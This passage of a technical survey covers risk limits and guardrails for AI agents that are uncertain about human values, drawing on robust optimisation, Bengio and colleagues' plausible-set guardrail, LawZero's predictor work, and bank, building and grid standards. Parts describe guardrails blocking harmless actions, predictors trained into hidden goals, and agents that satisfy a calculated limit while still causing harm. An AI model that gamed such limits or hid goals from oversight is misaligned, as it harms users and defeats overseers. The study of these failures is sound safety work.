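where φ is the standard normal density. The plan meets the robust constraint if this cost is at least θ. The smallest η that satisfies the condition gives the stricter limit, 1 − Φ(η).

| Radius θ, in standard deviations of the plan's score | Required margin η | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 5% |
| 0.004 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 0.017 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.052 | 3.09 | 0.1% |

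An average shift of 0.05 standard deviations is enough to cut ε by a factor of 50, because the adversary needs to move only the small share of probability near the threshold. Designers should therefore be careful about choosing a radius just because it sounds small.

For a fixed ε, each radius corresponds to exactly one stricter limit, so Ruan and colleagues tuned only the limit in their experiments. The robust problem is therefore no harder to solve than the original. For this kind of set, allowing for error in the posterior produces only plans that a lower ε would also select.

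Robustness affects expected utility too. Ruan and colleagues show that a plan's lowest expected return over a Wasserstein set is its ordinary expected return minus θ‖u‖, where u is the list of occupancy frequencies. With straight-line distance, this penalty is smallest for plans that spread their time over many states and actions, so that no single reward estimate matters too much.

When the reference distribution is made of sampled reward functions, as in BROIL, the robust constraint is not equivalent to one with a stricter ε. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* shows that the planner then needs a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each sample. A cruder guarantee, which is easy to calculate, is that with probability at least 1 − ε the plan scores no lower than its worst score over the samples minus (θ/ε)‖u‖. Lowering the score further would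 require moving a reward function by more than θ/ε, which an adversary limited to an average movement of θ can do for at most a share ε of the probability. At ε = 0.05, the penalty is 20 times the one for expected return.

A planner can also use a set defined by the mean and covariance of the rewards. If both are known exactly, the required margin at ε = 0.05 is the 4.36 standard deviations calculated earlier. If the variance around the estimated mean could be twice the estimate, and the mean could be off by half a standard deviation, the margin rises to about 6.7.

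In principle, data can determine the radius. Simeone gives a formula for k possible states and n observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by a total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences) of at most

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If this radius covers the true distribution, the worst-case expected utility over the set is a lower bound on what the agent will get on average. Without such a margin, the true value of a given action falls short of its estimate about half the time. For three candidates and 95% confidence, reducing the radius to 0.02, the most error Bold can tolerate, takes about 6,300 observations, each of which must show the agent which candidate was right in that case. An assistant with many users might collect that many, but an agent looking for one correct utility function can't, so its radius must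 be chosen by judgement.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, protect against wrong probabilities in another way. They treat harm as a yes/no event, H, and each theory in the agent's posterior gives a probability of H for each action. A theory describes how the world produces the agent's observations, and can also cover what counts as harm. They want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, which the agent doesn't know, so that a guardrail can reject actions whose limit is too high.

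Suppose one of the agent's theories is right, but the agent doesn't know which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can give the wrong answer if most of the theories disagree with the right one. The highest estimate can't be too low, but it may come from an implausible theory, so the guardrail should use only theories that are reasonably plausible.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The guardrail can then use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Call the true theory τ*, the selected one τ̃, and the harm probability h. Once τ* has the highest posterior probability,

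P(τ*)·h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃)·h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*)·h(τ*),

and dividing by P(τ*) shows that h(τ̃) is at least h(τ*). The drawback is that nobody can tell when the true theory has reached first place.

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because they depend on its earlier actions. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that if the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises on average. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, the chance that it ever falls to a twentieth of its prior is at most one in twenty.

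The set of plausible theories depends on a number α between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and includes a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability under any theory in the set, which is an upper bound on the true harm probability whenever the set contains the true theory. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the set contains that theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

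In the running example, U1 is always in the set. U2 is in the set if α is at most 0.07/0.97, or about 0.072, and U3 is in it if α is at most 0.03. Harm here means a score below zero. At α = 0.05, the guardrail allows Bold because U3 is not in the set, and rejects Moderate because of U2. The 5% chance constraint gave the same results. At α = 0.03, the guardrail allows only Cautious. Like a chance constraint, the guardrail does not depend on the size of the loss.

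Unlike a chance constraint, this rule depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.70, ten similar ones have 0.03 each, and a plan is harmful under all ten. Under a chance constraint, the plan's failure probability is 0.30. But at α = 0.05, none of the ten is in the plausible set, so the guardrail estimates the harm probability as zero. If the designer merged the ten into one candidate with a probability of 0.30, it would be in the set and the guardrail would reject the plan. The theorem does not cover this case because α is too large. If each of the ten had a prior of 0.03, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.0015.

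The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If the prior is zero, no value of α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. If the two theories put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, a surplus of ten heads makes the agent 98% confident in the first theory. As the tosses continue, the lead keeps swinging between heads and tails, so the agent becomes almost certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often. An agent that considered only two extreme accounts of a person with moderate preferences could behave in the same way.

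If the data are independent and the true theory is not among those the agent considers, the posterior usually concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations. These theories may still be wrong about harm, particularly if the agent has never observed any.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that also appeared in a hidden list, and each reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updated them after each reward.

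If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The level was about the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. This imitates situations in which something users want, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. A guardrail rejected an action if its estimate of the probability of harm exceeded a limit C. The episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

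| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Under the true list, which the agent would not normally know | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than with the true list |
| Under the list with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | Few deaths and little reward |
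| Highest in the plausible set, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at larger C |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |

At intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. At C = 0.1 and high α, the agent died so early that its reward also began to fall. A limit of C = 0.1 allows every action a 10% chance of causing an explosion, and an agent that takes 25 such actions has only about a 7% chance of surviving them all.

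A 95% guarantee in this experiment requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is so close to zero that the guardrail rejects almost everything. With larger values of α, the highest estimate in the set still exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

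These results don't give much reason to prefer the plausible set to a plain average, which is a pooled chance constraint with ε = C. However, the experiment couldn't show the plausible set's main advantage. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, and 1,024 lists are few enough for exact updating. The posterior therefore had none of the three faults, and the plausible-set guardrail sacrificed performance for protection that the agent didn't need. A fairer test would give the agent a wrong prior or leave the true list out of its candidates.

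Overcaution is likely to get worse in larger problems. If α is 0.00005 and the leading theory has a probability of 50%, the plausible set can contain up to 10,000 other theories, and any one of them can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

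Some overcaution may be unavoidable even when the rules are certain. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite string. It proves that a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. For policies with no such algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard would block permitted outputs in practice.

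### Readings of an ambiguous specification

Bengio and colleagues also allow theories to differ over what a safety specification means. Suppose a household robot's owner tells it not to damage anything. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to "damage" meaning only breakages, 0.3 to it including scratches, and 0.1 to it including moving anything from its place.

Even if the robot knows exactly what an action will do, the result may be harmful under some readings and harmless under others. The harm probability under each reading is then 0 or 1, so the highest probability across the plausible set is also 0 or 1. The limit C no longer matters, and the guardrail becomes the worst-case rule applied to plausible readings. Only α determines which readings can block an action. At α = 0.1 or below, the strictest reading is in the set, so the robot may not tidy up.

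Ordinary experience won't correct this, because watching a cup move across a table provides no evidence about whether moving it counts as damage. The readings of "damage" therefore keep the relative probabilities that the prior gave them. The result for independent data doesn't apply, because it requires theories that predict different observations. The plausible-set bound still holds, but the robot stays overcautious until it gets evidence about what "damage" means, such as an answer from its owner or a demonstration in which she tidies the room. But an agent that can interfere with how people record harm may corrupt that evidence.

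The assumption that the truth has positive prior probability now means that the intended reading is among the candidates. This is a strong assumption if whoever wrote the specification never thought about the case at hand, since there may be no intended reading.

### LawZero's later work

Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems: limiting overcaution, estimating the posterior efficiently, searching efficiently for a cautious theory, working with partial theories, assigning a probability to harm described in ordinary language, and correcting for errors in a learned estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these. The work comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio.

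The proposed predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given a fixed set of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training must not reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate the harm from releasing an answer or taking an action.

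This approach describes harm in ordinary language, since a statement such as "this action will injure someone" can be given a probability. If a statement is ambiguous, the predictor is supposed to remain uncertain about its meaning rather than settle confidently on the wrong reading. The paper assumes that enough data and computation will achieve this, and proposes tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

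To make estimation efficient and allow for partial theories, the design adds an Explainer, a model that suggests a few unobserved facts relevant to a question. The predictor estimates how probable those facts are and averages over them, so it doesn't have to specify a complete theory of the world. The guardrail uses this averaged estimate instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory, which largely removes the need to search for a cautious theory. This guardrail most closely resembles the one in the bandit experiment that averaged over the posterior.

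The guardrail also compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If abstaining carries a 1% risk of harm and acting a 2% risk, acting roughly doubles the odds. The comparison keeps the guardrail from rejecting every option just because even doing nothing is somewhat risky, but it doesn't limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks.

The paper recommends a safety margin to allow for errors in the learned estimate. If the predictor's estimates are within one percentage point of the exact posterior, a guardrail meant to keep the probability of harm below 5% should require an estimate below 4%. The paper also proves that confident mistakes, such as an estimate above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, become vanishingly rare as training continues. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior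 on the questions people will ask. The paper leaves measuring the remaining error to future work and sets aside adversarial questions, which are the most likely to expose that error.

The paper's main theorem is about another danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. To cause serious harm of the kind considered, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. The probability of getting such a predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, at any level of training loss, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. The researchers argue that both are small but do not measure them.

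The new work still assumes that the predictor can express a correct model of the world and gives it a positive prior probability. The researchers defend this assumption by allowing models written in language, mathematics or computer code of any length, a much broader set than 1,024 vectors. They define safety relative to the exact posterior and treat whether that posterior captures the relevant hazards as a separate question. They also do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, so their accuracy argument covers what a user wants, if there is a fact about it, but not necessarily what the user ought to want.

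LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor. A predictor that honestly reports a 3% probability for U3 when the evidence supports 12% would be making a one-off honest mistake, and a 5% chance constraint would allow Bold.

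## How thresholds are set and calibrated in practice

The 5% limit in the running example has had no justification so far. The simplest way to justify such a number is to compare costs, as Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, do for a structure that may fail. Suppose that a repair costs C_R and is certain to prevent the failure, while a failure costs C_F. If the failure probability is P, doing nothing has an expected cost of P·C_F. The owner should therefore repair the structure when

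P > C_R / C_F.

In the worked example, a failure costs society ten times as much as a repair, so society's threshold for repair is a failure probability, P, of 0.10. The owner would lose only three times the repair cost and, without regulation, would wait until P reached one third. A regulation that requires repairs when P is above 0.10 therefore changes the owner's decision only when P is between 0.10 and one third.

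The regulator could instead change the owner's costs. A fine of seven repair costs per failure would raise the owner's loss from three repair costs to ten. A subsidy covering 70% of each repair would have the same effect on the ratio of failure loss to repair cost. Pozzi and colleagues also calculate a combination in which the fines cover the subsidies, with a fine of about four repair costs and a subsidy of 30%. They assume that 35% of structures need repair and that the rest have an average failure probability of 4%. Any of these schemes makes the constraint redundant. The constraint is also redundant for an AI system whose candidate utility functions already include every cost at the right size.

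For an agent with a fallback plan, falling back takes the place of the repair, and the benefit the agent gives up takes the place of the repair cost. Bold scores 89 points more than Cautious on average if U3 is wrong, and 1005 points less if U3 is right. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore prefers Bold when the probability of U3 is below 89/(89 + 1005), or about 8%. The denominator includes the 89 because the agent gives up that benefit only when Bold would have succeeded.

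The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If Bold scored −10,000 under U3, its threshold would be 0.9%. Moderate scores 55 points more than Cautious if U1 is right and 18 points less on average otherwise, so its threshold is about 75%. A single limit of 5% is somewhat too strict for Bold, far too strict for Moderate, and too lax for Bold if it scored −10,000 under U3.

### The price implied by a limit

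A designer who picks ε directly still implicitly decides how much expected utility avoiding a failure is worth. This value is the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable expected utility rises as ε increases. Suppose the agent may choose at random between Bold and Cautious, and the constraint is pooled. Following Bold instead of Cautious adds 56.4 points of expected utility and 0.03 of failure probability. Up to ε = 0.03, each extra percentage point of permitted failure probability therefore adds 18.8 points, so the shadow price is 1880 points per failure. Above 0.03 the shadow price is zero, because the agent already always follows Bold.

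If the agent can't randomise, its choice determines only a range for the price. The price works like Arzac's fixed penalty, so a designer who accepts the agent choosing Bold over Cautious is implicitly setting that penalty below 1880 points. Lowering ε to 0.02 forces the agent to choose Cautious, which makes sense only if the penalty is higher than that. A designer who lowered the limit because 2% sounded safer probably wouldn't realise they had made this assumption.

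*Challenges in Stochastic Programming* (Wets, 1994) gives a related result for shortages priced per unit instead of per failure. Suppose a heating-oil supplier can add a barrel of capacity for $1, and each barrel of unmet demand costs q dollars. The extra barrel saves q only when there is a shortage. At the best capacity, its cost equals its expected saving, so 1 = εq, where ε is the probability of a shortage. A 5% limit on that probability therefore implies that a missing barrel costs $20, and a 1% limit implies $100.

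Wets's result applies only when each constraint is separate and only the required amount is uncertain. But he argues that planners need to translate a chance constraint into costs whatever their reason for using it. A contract may specify the level of reliability, for example, or the planner may find the cost of a shortage too troublesome to calculate.

### Choosing from a curve

Many designers can't say in advance how much expected return they would give up to reduce risk. Wets describes how portfolio managers handle this by calculating the lowest variance available at each expected return, plotting the results as a curve, and letting the investor pick a point on it. In his view, building a model should be a way to discover the decision maker's preferences, because people can rarely state them at the outset.

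The same method works with expected utility and CVaR. In the running example at ε = 0.05, moving from Cautious to Moderate adds 47.7 points of expected utility and lowers CVaR by 21. Moving from Moderate to Bold adds only 8.7 points and lowers CVaR by another 576. Most designers would probably stop at Moderate.

That choice only loosely constrains the trade-off, because anyone willing to give up between 0.44 and 66 points of CVaR for a point of expected utility would choose Moderate. In BROIL, this range corresponds to a λ between about 0.31 and 0.985. Choices on other tasks would narrow the range.

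The designer should also be careful about reusing a floor in the next task. If every score there were ten times as large, Moderate would have a CVaR of −160, and the old floor of −20 would rule it out. A fixed trade-off between the mean and CVaR would still select Moderate.

### The dispute over published applications

In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) examined the published applications of chance constraints and found little evidence that planners used them with the necessary care. They compared the method to stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner models the response to a shortage and its cost. They argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost when a planner replaces those costs with a chance constraint, even if the two problems are mathematically equivalent. They concluded that chance-constrained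 programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value for computation.

In the heating-oil example, suppose the cost of capacity doubles to $2 a barrel while the limit stays at 5%. The implied cost of a missing barrel then doubles to $40, although nothing has changed for the customers. A planner who had set that cost at $20 would instead have let the probability of a shortage rise to 10%.

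In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied that their critics had analysed a very simple artificial example incorrectly and used it to condemn the whole method, and they listed other deficiencies in their critics' article. But an error in one example wouldn't show that the published applications had justified their limits. In 1994 Wets still knew of very few studies that related chance constraints to costs, which suggests that the critics' complaint about practice was fair.

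### Bank capital

Banks must hold capital against trading losses. The Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors from many countries, sets the international standard. In *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995), it proposed letting banks use their own models to calculate the amount. The amount would be three times the ten-day 99% value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods.

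GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* explains why the factor was set at three. Comparisons with banks' actual trading results suggested that this provided enough capital, and the banks' stress tests also influenced the decision. The Basel Committee reported commenters' objections that the factor was too high and might discourage banks from using models.

The multiplier had more effect than the 1% threshold on how much capital banks held. If losses were normally distributed, three times the 99% VaR would be about seven standard deviations, and the probability of a larger loss would be below two in a trillion. The multiplier wasn't chosen to reach that probability, but to cover events that the models left out, such as sudden breaks in the market.

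The 2008 financial crisis showed that the cushion was too small. When the Basel Committee reviewed its rules, it attributed the use of VaR largely to historical precedent and industry practice, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the cutoff. The banks had also fitted their models to recent data, so their capital requirements were low just before the crisis and much higher during it.

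The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, which is CVaR at ε = 0.025. The Committee expected this level to capture a "broadly similar" amount of risk, with more stable results and often less sensitivity to extreme observations. For a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, with VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.34. For Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR. The new level thus preserved the old standard for normally distributed losses and was not based on a new estimate of what a bank failure costs.

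The Committee made two other changes that affect the tail without changing ε. Banks must calibrate expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months in a record going back to at least 2005. Few banks have data that old for every source of risk, so they calculate stressed expected shortfall for a smaller set of sources and scale it up. If expected shortfall for the smaller set is 60 under stress and 20 today, and for the full set is 22 today, the scaled figure is 60 × 22/20 = 66.

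The other change limits the credit for diversification, because correlations between markets are unstable and positions that usually offset each other may lose money together in a crisis. The 2013 proposal averages the expected shortfall of the whole portfolio with the sum of the expected shortfalls for each broad class of risk. This is a compromise between trusting the estimated correlations and assuming that the worst losses all coincide. A designer who is unsure whether one mistaken belief about values would spoil several tasks at once could use a similar average.

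### Back-testing

Supervisors check a bank's model by counting exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the model's one-day 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires two counts and uses the higher. One covers actual losses, and the other covers the losses the bank would have made if it had kept the previous day's positions. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so gaps in the data can't lower the count.

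Counting exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's estimate, can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates the error rates for different cutoffs, assuming the days are independent. A model with 97% coverage is expected to have exceptions on 3% of days, instead of the 1% expected with 99% coverage.

| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
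|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |
| 13 or more | 0.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 51.8% |

Because no cutoff keeps both kinds of error low, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that probability reaches 99.99%.

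The capital multiplier rises with the number of exceptions, from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five and 2.00 at ten. The increases are meant to roughly restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for a normal distribution the 99% VaR is 1.13 times the 98% VaR, which matches the ratio of 1.70 to 1.50. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 1.33, which matches the ratio of 2.00 to 1.50. The Committee says concern about fat tails also influenced its choice.

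The limit for an individual trading desk is much looser. A desk has to give up its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% in a year. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR five times as often as they should would stay within the 99% limit (last row of the table) about half the time.

Back-testing counts breaches of a one-day VaR, while the capital requirement depends on expected shortfall over longer periods and under stress. In the test, a loss slightly above the VaR counts the same as a ruinous one. The test uses a one-day period because a bank's positions change too much over several days for a fair comparison.

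Competition has since affected the rules as much as evidence about risk has. The Committee finished its revision in 2016 and, after studying the effects on banks, replaced it in 2019 with *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*. Its members first agreed to apply the standard from 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes two European postponements, which moved the date to January 2027. It also adds a temporary multiplier, until the end of 2029, to offset any increase in a bank's capital requirement. The Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* justifies these measures by the need to keep European banks competitive while other countries delay. In March 2026 American regulators issued a new version of their own proposal to replace their VaR-based measure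 with expected shortfall, without saying when it would first apply (Orrick, 2026).

Few banks may end up using the measure in their own models. BMO and UBS, already subject to the new rules, chose the standardised method instead (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the latest reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

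### Buildings

Structural engineers usually express a failure probability P as a reliability index β, where P = Φ(−β). This β is unrelated to the β that measures a person's reliability. The European standard EN 1990 recommends an index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. It recommends 4.3 where a collapse would have severe consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be minor.

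Building-code writers based many of their reliability targets on existing buildings. In *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues (1980) calculated the reliability indices of structural members designed under the US rules of the time, then chose new safety factors that would give similar results. Their targets were about 3.0 for ordinary gravity loads, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. The earthquake target implies a failure probability about 30 times as high as the gravity target does. This difference came from existing practice, not from a judgement that collapse in an earthquake is 30 times more acceptable.

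This method relies on old designs that had a long record of acceptable performance, even if nobody knew their exact failure probability. The new code could keep that performance while removing inconsistencies between materials and types of load. But the method also preserves any waste or excessive risk in the old rules.

Collapses are too rare to provide much of a check. EN 1990 also warns that its reliability index doesn't necessarily indicate how often structures will fail, because the calculation leaves out human error. The index is mainly useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions.

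Later targets take costs into account explicitly. For structures with moderate failure consequences, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of engineers, recommends an annual index of 4.2 if extra safety has a normal cost and 3.3 if it is expensive. These indices permit failure probabilities of about 1 in 75,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year, respectively. This follows the cost-ratio rule, since a higher cost of prevention justifies a higher probability of failure.

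### Electricity supply

Many North American power systems plan to run short of generating capacity on no more than one day in ten years. Engineers were discussing standards of this kind in the 1940s, and utilities adopted the figure mainly by judgement and custom. It can mean 0.1 days per year with a shortage of any length, or 24 hours of shortage in ten years, which is 2.4 hours per year.

How a shortage threshold is read greatly affects the cost it implies. Suppose a megawatt of reserve capacity costs $100,000 a year. If shortages total 2.4 hours a year, the capacity is worth building only if a megawatt-hour of lost supply costs at least $41,700. If there is one three-hour shortage in ten years, that minimum rises to about $333,000.

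Great Britain instead based its electricity reliability standard on costs. In 2013 the government estimated that new capacity cost about £47,000 per megawatt per year and that consumers valued lost supply at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.8 hours of expected shortfall a year, which the government rounded to three. Critics of this standard can dispute either estimate, but they would have little to examine if it had been set by custom.

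Planners check both kinds of standard by simulating demand, weather and equipment failures, because the historical record contains too few shortages. The simulations can be badly wrong if they omit a cause that many failures share. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled many power plants and much of their gas supply at once, and millions of people lost power. In 2024 the state's regulator kept the one-in-ten-years limit on how often shortages may occur, but added limits on how long a shortage may last and how much demand may go unserved. The bank regulators had made a similar correction when they replaced VaR with expected shortfall.

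### How much testing can establish

Suppose that an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were ε, the chance of such a record would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true probability is below ε, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

The earlier figure of about 300 draws for a 1% limit comes from this calculation. A 5% limit needs only 59 trials without a failure, while a limit of one in a million needs about three million. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/ε. For the building target of 7 in 100,000, engineers would need to observe more than 40,000 similar buildings for 50 years without a collapse. Even a bank with no exceptions in 250 days could claim with 95% confidence only that its exception rate was below about 1.2%.

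The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases the agent will face later. These requirements are a serious problem when the uncertainty is about values. If an agent performs 300 tasks for one person using the same mistaken utility function, the tasks are not 300 independent tests of that function. They may all go well because none involves anything the function gets wrong. For example, if a robot has crossed 300 patches of dirt and no lava, its successes don't show whether its utility function is right about lava.

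### Calibrating uncertainty about values

A bank can count its exceptions because a loss is a number that the bank and its supervisor can both verify. An agent with several candidate utility functions has no comparable count. Somebody has to judge whether a result was unacceptable, and that judgement is imperfect evidence about the right utility function.

The nearest equivalent is a set of human judgements that the designer keeps out of training. Reviewers would label plans or results as acceptable or unacceptable, and the designer would compare the labels with the agent's predicted failure probabilities. As in the bank rules, a missing judgement should probably count as a failure.

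Reviewers' mistakes greatly increase the number of cases the test needs. If reviewers are always right, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 1,550 independent cases. If they miss 20% of the unacceptable results and wrongly reject 5% of the acceptable ones, they would reject 5.75% of results at a true rate of 1% and 6.5% at a true rate of 2%. The test would then need about 11,000 cases.

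Checking predictions of individual choices isn't enough either. Suppose a reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first of two answers with probability 0.8. The agent may be sure that she slightly prefers it but know that her choices are noisy. Or it may have two candidate utility functions, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and expect her to choose reliably under either one. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the less probable candidate exists only in the second, where a plan that fails under it has a failure probability of 0.2.

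Repeated questions can separate the two explanations. If her choices are noisy, two independent answers to equivalent questions will agree 68% of the time. If the uncertainty is about her utility function, they will always agree. A test set should therefore include several related judgements from each person, since single comparisons from many people can't distinguish the two. The designer would also have to allow for people remembering their earlier answers.

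Recent work on reward uncertainty covers only part of this problem. Bajgar and colleagues could measure how often their 90% intervals contained the true reward because they had created the grid worlds and knew that reward. With real people, nobody knows the true reward, so the intervals can't be checked this way. *RewardUQ* found that a reward model's uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the underlying language model, so a designer who replaces that model should repeat the calibration before relying on the old ε.

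Structural codes suggest another approach, calibrating the rule against plans that people have already accepted or rejected. Suppose reviewers who understand the stakes accept Moderate and reject Bold. No chance constraint with a threshold of 0 can reproduce their judgements, because accepting Moderate requires ε to be at least 0.10 and rejecting Bold requires it to be below 0.03. A CVaR floor at ε = 0.05 can reproduce them if it is above −592 and no higher than −16. Calibrating against past judgements therefore helps the designer choose the form of the rule as well as the number.

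This seems the most promising method to borrow, but it repeats the reviewers' oversights. If they accepted Bold only because nobody had thought of U3, the designer would set the floor at −592 or lower. A reviewer's approval of a plan that nobody has carried out is much weaker evidence than the record of old buildings, which had stood through decades of wind and snow before engineers calibrated new codes to them.

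Most policies for advanced AI don't set a numerical limit on the probability of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies define such limits but base most decisions on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. They consider limits on risk more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to define and justify measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, but lets the developers choose the levels.

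These policies address dangers such as help with building weapons, not the chance that an agent has misunderstood its user's goals. The percentages proposed for guardrails are more relevant to misunderstood goals, but they are mostly illustrations. Bengio and colleagues tried several values of the threshold C in their bandit experiment, and LawZero used 5% to explain how a safety margin works. Neither set the limit by weighing the harm an action could cause against what would be lost by refusing to act.

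## How a constraint can be gamed

Even a carefully chosen limit restricts only the quantity that the agent calculates. An agent that searches hard for the best plan within the limit will tend to find plans that satisfy the calculation and still do the harm the limit was meant to prevent. Ordinary optimisation is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

### Moving losses into the permitted tail

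Bold passes a 5% chance constraint because its catastrophe occurs under a candidate utility function that the constraint allows the agent to ignore. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows that investors under such a constraint deliberately place their losses in the outcomes they are allowed to ignore. In the paper's model, an investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date and must keep the probability of ending below a floor to at most ε. The investor can buy protection against any state of the market, but protection against a crash costs the most.

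The cheapest way to comply is to insure fully against moderate losses, so that wealth in those states ends exactly at the floor, and to leave the worst states, with a total probability of exactly ε, uninsured. The choice of uninsured states doesn't depend on the investor's preferences or starting wealth. Paying for the insurance reduces wealth in both the good states and the uninsured ones, so the largest losses are larger than they would be without the constraint.

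One of their examples is an investor with logarithmic utility, a one-year horizon, a floor at 90% of starting wealth and ε = 0.01. Their formulas imply that this investor ends below the floor about 28% of the time without the constraint and 1% of the time with it. But in the worst 1% of cases, the constrained investor keeps at most 40% of starting wealth, compared with at most 45% for the unconstrained one. When the market has fallen far enough to put the floor in doubt, the constrained investor may also hold more shares than the unconstrained one, because a recovery could still lift wealth back to the floor. If many investors follow the same rule, it makes falling markets more volatile.

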